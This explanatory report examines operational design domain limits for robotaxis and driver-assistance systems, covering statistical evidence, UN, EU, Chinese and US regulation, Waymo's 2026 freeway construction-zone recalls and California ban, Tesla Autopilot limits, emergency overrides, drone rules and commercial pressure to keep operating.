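### When the evidence goes out of date

Evidence about a place weakens as the place changes. Road crews move lanes, cities build roundabouts and paint wears off. Waymo's recall over freeway construction zones involved conditions that appear and disappear every week. An operator can detect many such changes by comparing its cars' sensor data with the map, then keep the cars off a changed street until somebody has checked it.

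Changes in climate are slower and easier to overlook. Air can hold about 7% more water vapor for each degree Celsius of warming, and the heaviest downpours tend to intensify by a similar amount. If hourly rainfall in wet hours follows an exponential distribution with an average of 5 mm/h, raising every value by 7% nearly doubles the frequency of hours above 50 mm/h. A car with an ODD limit of 50 mm/h would then exceed it nearly twice as often, even though the car hadn't changed. An operator that uses 30 years of rainfall records to decide where flooding is unlikely should therefore give more weight to the recent ones.

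Software updates affect the first two claims, because they change the car itself. Suppose a fleet drives 2 million miles a week and receives a new version every six weeks. Each version covers 12 million miles, of which 12,000 are in a condition that makes up 0.1% of driving. Even if no failures occur in those 12,000 miles, they show only that the failure rate in that condition is below about one in 4,000 miles. That limit is 250 times higher than a target of one failure in a million miles.

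Developers therefore have to argue that some of the old evidence still applies. This is easy if an update changes only the cabin display, but harder if it retrains the neural network that detects pedestrians, because the new version may be better on average and worse in one kind of rain. Running both versions on the same stored scenes helps developers find such losses. If the new version fails none of 10,000 representative scenes that the old one passed, the developer can be 95% confident that it has introduced failures in fewer than about three in 10,000 scenes of that kind.

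That conclusion holds only if the scenes are new to the software. A team that uses the same 10,000 scenes to find and fix errors will eventually have a version that passes them all, and passing will no longer indicate how the software handles other scenes. Some scenes should stay hidden from the people who train the system.

### What robotaxi crash data can say about storms

Published crash data cover many miles on real streets, so they can support claims about the conditions in which the fleet drove. They are much less useful for bad weather, because operators pause service in the worst of it.

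Suppose human drivers have 4 crashes per million miles in ordinary weather and 12 in heavy rain, which makes up 2% of their driving. A robotaxi fleet skips 90% of the heavy rain. The table shows the overall crash rate if the robotaxis match human drivers in ordinary weather but differ in heavy rain.

| Drivers | Crashes per million miles in heavy rain | Crashes per million miles overall |
|---|---|---|
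| Humans | 12 | 4.16 |
| Robotaxis, as safe as humans in heavy rain | 12 | 4.02 |
| Robotaxis, ten times as dangerous in heavy rain | 120 | 4.24 |

In the second row, the fleet looks about 3% safer than human drivers even though it is no safer in any condition. That bias is too small to explain a large advantage in the overall rate. The third row is more worrying because the robotaxis are ten times as dangerous as people in heavy rain, yet their overall rate is only 2% higher than the human one, a difference that random variation could easily hide.

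Looking at heavy rain separately doesn't help much, because in 10 million miles this fleet would drive only about 20,000 in heavy rain. If it were as safe as human drivers, it would average 0.24 crashes over those 20,000 miles. If it were five times as dangerous, it would average 1.2 but still have a 29% chance of none. A record with no crashes in heavy rain would therefore be weak evidence of safety.

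The rain in the crash data is also mostly light, because an operator that pauses service when flooding is forecast keeps its cars running in drizzle but takes them off the road before a downpour. US crash reports for automated vehicles record the weather at the time of the crash but not the miles driven in that weather, and without those miles nobody can calculate a crash rate.

Crash counts may also leave out the events that bad weather causes most often. A car that stops in a flooded intersection or blocks an ambulance may not hit anything. Li and colleagues also call incidents per mile a potentially superficial measure, because a car can travel a long way without meeting a difficult situation. They would count the conflicts the car faced and record how each one ended.

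Operators could fill much of this gap without taking passengers into storms. They could publish miles driven, trips refused, and strandings as well as crashes, broken down by rainfall, visibility and temperature. They could also send cars out in bad weather with a trained driver at the wheel, as developers have to do anyway before widening the limits, and record what the software would have done. Floods and other conditions that are unsafe for the driver too would have to be tested on a track or in a simulator.

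## Who sets the limits and who may override them

In most places, the manufacturer declares the operational design domain (ODD), a regulator accepts or narrows it, and an operator decides each day whether conditions fall within it. In a robotaxi service, one company often both declares the ODD and makes the daily decision. If that company published records of refusals to operate and stranded vehicles, grouped by weather, outsiders could more easily question limits that it had largely set itself.

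The roles are more separate in aviation. An aircraft manufacturer proposes the limits, and the regulator approves them with the flight manual. The airline, a separate company, may set stricter limits, and a captain and a dispatcher apply them to each flight.

In California, companies that want to run driverless cars must give their ODD to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). In November 2025 the DMV approved a much larger operating area for Waymo, covering the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. Waymo gave no timetable for serving most of it. The state's utilities commission, the CPUC, then had to rule on an updated passenger safety plan for the expansion, and did so in August 2026. The approved area is therefore the maximum Waymo may serve. The area open to riders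 is smaller, and all of it may close on a stormy day.

A regulator depends heavily on the manufacturer's evidence, because nobody else has driven the system very far. California now requires 50,000 test miles with a driver on board before issuing a driverless permit for an ordinary car, and 500,000 for a heavy truck, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). By the rule of thumb in the previous section, 50,000 miles without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below one in 17,000 miles. A test of that length is enough to screen out immature systems, but it provides far too little evidence to confirm an ODD.

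The regulator also has to ask whether an exclusion will work. As with floodwater, a car whose ODD excludes construction zones must still recognize and avoid them, which may be as hard as driving through them safely.

### The new UN regulations

WP.29, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules, adopted two regulations on automated driving in June 2026. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that recognize one another's vehicle approvals, and it covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheeled vehicles. Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) also suits countries that don't approve vehicles before sale, such as the United States, and binds manufacturers only where a country writes it into national law.

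Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on July 30, and it will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object within six months of the notification.

GTR 26 requires the manufacturer to run a safety management system, test in simulation and on tracks and roads, write a safety case, and monitor its vehicles after sale, according to *ADS* (2026), a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks these rules. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reported that the draft set the standard of a "competent and careful human driver". Japan's delegate told WP.29 that both texts rely more on the safety case and on monitoring in service than on pass/fail tests, according to minutes reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated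 Driving Systems* (2026). The manufacturer therefore has to choose and defend its own limits, such as one for rainfall.

The duties at the ODD boundary come from guidelines that WP.29 issued in 2024 to prepare for the regulations. The system must recognize the boundaries of each feature's ODD, prevent activation unless the conditions are met, anticipate foreseeable exits from the ODD, and carry out a fallback when a condition no longer holds. Regulation 185 distinguishes features that can hand over to a fallback user from features that must operate without one. If a handover fails or nobody is there to take over, the system must bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which the UN texts call a "mitigated risk condition".

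These duties apply to each feature separately. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a 2026 compromise to have the official guidance refer to "an ADS feature" operating outside its ODD instead of "the ADS". A car with a highway feature and a parking feature has two ODDs. Using the highway feature in a garage would count as operation outside that feature's ODD, even though the parking feature could have driven there.

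### What the UN texts leave open

During the autumn of 2026, governments and safety groups listed problems with the regulations they had just adopted. Several of these problems concern what happens after an ODD exit.

One unsettled question is where the vehicle should stop. SAE pointed out in April that the text doesn't require a report when a vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition in an unsafe place, and doesn't define an unsafe place (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)). In July a drafting group postponed the question of stops that contribute to a collision. If SAE is right, a robotaxi that stopped on an elevated highway in Wuhan would have done what it was supposed to do, although a crash there might have to be reported on other grounds. Canada proposed in September that the text name the lane, the shoulder and a parking spot as possible resting positions, and require the system to select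 a minimal risk condition as well as try to reach one.

Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council want the text to state that a feature with a fallback user must go to a minimal risk condition if there isn't enough time for a handover. The fog bank 100 m ahead in the earlier example is such a case. Without the change, a system might comply by handing over to someone who had no chance of taking control safely.

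A September paper from the United Kingdom, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, discusses whether an automated driving feature should switch off after the vehicle leaves its ODD. It also offers three ways to handle data recording for features that don't need a fallback user. Investigators need those data to establish whether the system was still driving when something went wrong. A second British paper suggests requirements for a vehicle whose expected remote support doesn't arrive, as happened to Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power outage. A third identifies duties in Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment provision, so approval authorities have to work out their own tests.

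The working group that will take up these questions holds its first meeting in The Hague on December 7, 2026, and its drafts are due by January 2029. Authorities could therefore approve vehicles under the present wording for two years or more.

### Europe, China and the United States

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles. It requires the system to recognize its ODD boundaries and to begin a minimal-risk maneuver when it reaches one. The conditions to consider include rain, snow, fog, light and lane markings. Member states still regulate where and how the vehicles operate locally, so Germany can add its own approval of each operating area. A 2026 amendment extended the provisions on valet parking.

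China's standard, GB 44721:2026, is more specific about stopping. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of the rules for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles, if a Level 3 user doesn't take over, the car must be able to change lanes and should aim for the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. The user can then reactivate the system only after restarting the car, even if they were just slow to respond once. The restart requirement prevents the repeated stopping and starting that a single threshold can cause.

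The United States does not require federal approval. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can investigate defects and seek recalls afterward. On July 31, 2026, NHTSA began updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and opened a year-long comment period. The proposed chapters include work zones, remote assistance, safety cases and maintenance. The ODD has no chapter of its own, though the one on driverless deployment might cover it. The agency had also asked for public comment on the draft of GTR 26 to inform the US position (NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment*).

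| Rules | Legal force | After an ODD exit |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Expected from end of January 2027 in countries that apply it | Hand over or reach a minimal risk condition |
| EU 2022/1426 | In force since 2022 | Minimal-risk maneuver |
| China's GB 44721:2026 | New vehicle types from July 1, 2027; all types from July 1, 2028 | Roadside or another safe area if possible, otherwise the lane |
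| US federal guidance | Voluntary, with an update in progress | No binding duty |

American states therefore decide for themselves whether anyone reviews an ODD before cars use it, and what happens if it proves too wide.

### California closes its freeways to driverless Waymos

Waymo began carrying riders on freeways in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in six incidents in Phoenix on April 11 and 19, 2026, according to the recall report that NHTSA published. Waymo's internal safety committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved the cars' response to closures.

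On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes under construction. Elliot Slade, a passenger that month, recalled that the car sped up among the signs and flashing lights, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The committee restricted freeway driving again on May 19.

Waymo gave two explanations for the entries. The software had failed to recognize the zone, or it had given too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. Under the second explanation, a car could detect the cones and still drive between them, much as the car in San Antonio detected the flood and drove in.

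On June 8 Waymo decided to recall all 3,871 vehicles that could use freeways without a driver. New software was meant to recognize construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help cars that had entered a construction zone. Empty cars returned to freeways on June 25. Riders followed on July 29, starting in Phoenix, after what the company described as software upgrades, simulation and testing (*Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix*).

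The entries resumed in the autumn, with eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On November 5, three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that on November 6 a car tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front to slow it down.

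On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. It called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the new incidents had come after "prior restrictions and corrective actions", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo then stopped freeway driving in its other markets too. On November 19 it filed a second recall, covering 4,488 vehicles, with no remedy ready. Until there is one, the cars stay off freeways. (Waymo had likewise tightened its weather limits while it worked on the flood defect.)

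The DMV could not have issued this order a year earlier. Until April 28, 2026, its only formal sanction was to suspend or revoke a permit. When cars from the robotaxi company Cruise blocked emergency crews in August 2023, the agency had to persuade Cruise to halve its fleet. Under the new rules, it can reduce the fleet, limit its hours, remove any part of the ODD, such as a road type, or require a test driver in the car. Waymo could therefore continue on surface streets, where it provided most of its more than half a million weekly trips. A regulator will probably hesitate longer to act if its only option is to shut down a whole service.

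Waymo said the freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and it cites a much lower rate of serious crashes than human drivers have. As with storms, though, an average over all driving is weak evidence about the risk in a closed lane where people are working. A car that enters one at speed could kill a worker in its path.

The first fix may have had some effect. Freeway service had since expanded, and without the number of miles driven, nobody outside the company can tell whether entries into closed lanes became rarer per mile. The second recall may also concern a somewhat different fault. But the autumn incidents do show that the fix was inadequate and that Waymo's testing in June and July had not revealed this. NHTSA is investigating a similar failure on ordinary streets, where Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses. Most of those incidents came after the company said it had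 deployed a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

Waymo has to satisfy the DMV that its corrections work before its driverless cars can return to freeways. Eleven incidents in 40 days is about one every 3.6 days. Waymo would need roughly 109 days without an incident, at the same level of driving, to be 95% confident that a new fix had reduced the rate by 90%. It would need longer if incidents come in clusters, as three cars entering one closure suggests they do. Waymo can't gather that evidence with driverless cars in California, so it will have to rely on simulation, closed tracks and freeway driving with trained staff at the wheel. The DMV has not published a numerical standard for any of these.

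### Driver assistance outside its stated conditions

A regulator can narrow the operational design domain of a driverless car because the car is supposed to enforce it. At Level 2, the driver decides whether conditions are suitable, so the limits may exist only as a warning in the owner's manual.

In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck that was crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and its driver died. Tesla's manual recommended the steering feature for limited-access highways, which have no cross traffic, but the car let drivers use it elsewhere. In 2017 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but can't make rules, responded by asking Tesla and five other manufacturers to limit Level 2 systems to the conditions for which they were designed. It also asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify that the manufacturers had done so.

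A very similar crash killed another Tesla driver in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019. Tesla told NTSB staff that ODD limits don't apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment. The five other manufacturers replied to the recommendation by describing their safeguards. Tesla still hadn't formally answered it in October 2021, when the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to Elon Musk about it. NHTSA said it had no plans to develop the verification method.

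Tesla's argument is consistent with SAE International's definitions and has some practical merit. A driver can see roadworks that aren't on the map, and a system that switched off whenever its confidence was low would hand back control at awkward moments. But the driver has to judge both what the road is like and what the system can handle there. Although anyone can see that a highway has cross traffic, few drivers know whether their car will detect the side of a truck.

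The objection is also weak for limits that are easy to check. General Motors restricts its hands-free Super Cruise to roads it has mapped, so restricting a feature by road type is possible. Weather limits are harder to enforce, as the investigation into Tesla's cameras shows. A reasonable compromise would be for the car to refuse to engage the feature on roads it can identify as unsuitable, and to warn the driver about conditions it can only estimate.

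In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars to add warnings and checks, including some for steering assistance outside controlled-access highways. The recall didn't confine the feature to those highways, and in April 2024 NHTSA began examining whether the recall was sufficient. No federal rule requires a Level 2 feature to refuse to operate outside its stated conditions, and the guidance now under revision is for automated driving systems, which start at Level 3. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep a capable system at Level 2, because if they called it Level 3, they would be expected to make the car enforce its limits.

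### The pilot's emergency authority

A US aviation rule, 14 CFR 91.3, makes the pilot in command the final authority on the operation of an aircraft. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break any of the general operating rules "to the extent required to meet that emergency". For example, a pilot with a fire on board can land at a closed airport or use up the fuel reserve to reach a runway. The FAA can ask for a written report afterward.

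The power applies only in flight, so it doesn't excuse taking off in bad weather, and the person using it is trained, licensed and on board.

Suppose a wildfire is approaching a house, and the owner's only car has no steering wheel and refuses to drive in thick smoke. The car's visibility limit is based on the assumption that staying put is safe. If the owner has a 10% chance of dying at home and a 2% chance of dying on the road, the refusal makes the owner five times as likely to die. Under the decision rule given at the start, the car should drive.

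The car could drive more slowly than it would in clear air. With a detection range of only 10 m, it could travel at almost 20 mph on a dry road and still stop in time, according to the stopping-distance formula. At that speed it could cover 3 miles in about nine minutes.

The strongest reason for caution about letting owners override the limits in an emergency is the risk to others. Firefighters and people fleeing on foot may be on the road, and a car that gets stuck could block the only way out of a neighborhood. Abandoned cars slowed the evacuation of Paradise, California, in 2018. Owners may also declare false emergencies for ordinary reasons, such as getting to work on time.

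These are reasons to restrict an override rather than forbid it. The override could lower the car's top speed, record the reason for its use, notify the authorities, and be easier to activate under an official evacuation order. It should apply to limits based only on an estimated risk, such as poor visibility, a low reserve or an overdue inspection, but not to a failure that leaves the car unable to brake or steer. The developer would have to test the car in this mode beforehand, including in smoke.

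California's rules so far give emergency powers mainly to officials. They can declare a zone that automated vehicles may not enter and that any already inside must leave, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. State law also provides for emergency responders to move a car or have it moved. This should keep empty robotaxis out of the way of fire engines. But a resident of the zone without a car could not summon a robotaxi, and a robotaxi already inside might be ordered to leave through smoke it is not allowed to drive in under its own operating limits.

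The obvious way to override a car with a steering wheel is to drive it manually, but the UN texts may let the car refuse. Canada and its partners propose that a feature that doesn't need a fallback user should begin a handover only if it determines that the person is available to drive, and that the system should be able to take back full control if the person isn't driving safely. This would stop a drunk passenger from taking the wheel, but it could also stop a sober one if the driver-monitoring camera had failed. The car therefore needs a way to resolve disagreements about who is fit to drive.

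### Drones without a pilot in command

Under present US rules, every small commercial drone has a remote pilot in command, who has final authority over the flight and may break rules in an emergency. In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a rule for routine flights beyond the operator's visual line of sight, which would move that responsibility from the pilot to a company. An executive order called for a final rule by early 2026, but the FAA was still taking comments at that point on which aircraft should give way to others.

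The proposal covers drones that weigh up to 1,320 pounds and fly no higher than 400 feet. The manufacturer would set the drone's operating limits and declare that it meets accepted standards. The FAA would approve the area where the operating company may fly. An "operations supervisor" would be responsible for the company's flights as a whole, and "flight coordinators" would watch them and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a pilot's license.

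The supervisor would therefore have final authority to refuse flights, and a coordinator could stop a particular flight. Software would probably make most of these decisions on a normal day by comparing wind and battery charge with the manufacturer's limits. That is sensible if one person oversees many drones, since nobody can plan dozens of flights at once by hand. But an employee who grounds a whole delivery fleet has less protection against a manager who wants it in the air than a licensed pilot who refuses to fly, because the pilot can cite a legal duty and the need to protect a license. The final text may assign these duties differently.

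### Commercial pressure

Every refusal costs the operator money. If a city's 1,000 robotaxis each carry 25 riders a day at $20 a ride, a one-day pause costs $500,000 in fares. The company can see that loss in its accounts the next morning, but it has no record of any accident the pause prevented. After several pauses for storms that turned out to be mild, managers may start to think the limit is too strict. They could be right, or the storms could have been mild by chance.

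Waymo's conduct on freeways in 2026 was mixed in this respect. In May it restricted its cars within a day of the Bay Area entries, without an order from the state. In the autumn, incidents continued for almost six weeks, and Waymo announced a general pause only after the DMV acted. During the California storm of November 18, it reduced the fleet before stopping it, which also looks like a decision to keep some service going as long as possible. None of this proves that revenue decided the matter, because riders' need for transport is also a reason for the same choices.

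Aviation has several ways to resist pressure to fly when it isn't safe. At a large US airline, the captain and a licensed dispatcher share responsibility for releasing a flight, and either can stop it. Many air ambulance services don't tell the pilot how ill the patient is until the pilot has decided whether the weather is safe, because a pilot who knows that a child is dying may be tempted to accept an unsafe flight. A robotaxi company could similarly give the decision to pause service to staff who don't see the day's bookings and whose pay doesn't depend on them.

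Outside scrutiny would also help. California now requires companies to report each time a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away. The report includes how long the car was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether any of the company's other cars were stuck at the same time. If the reports show a cluster of stranded cars during a storm for which the company had a forecast, the DMV can ask why the service was still running. It can also now set a weather limit itself.
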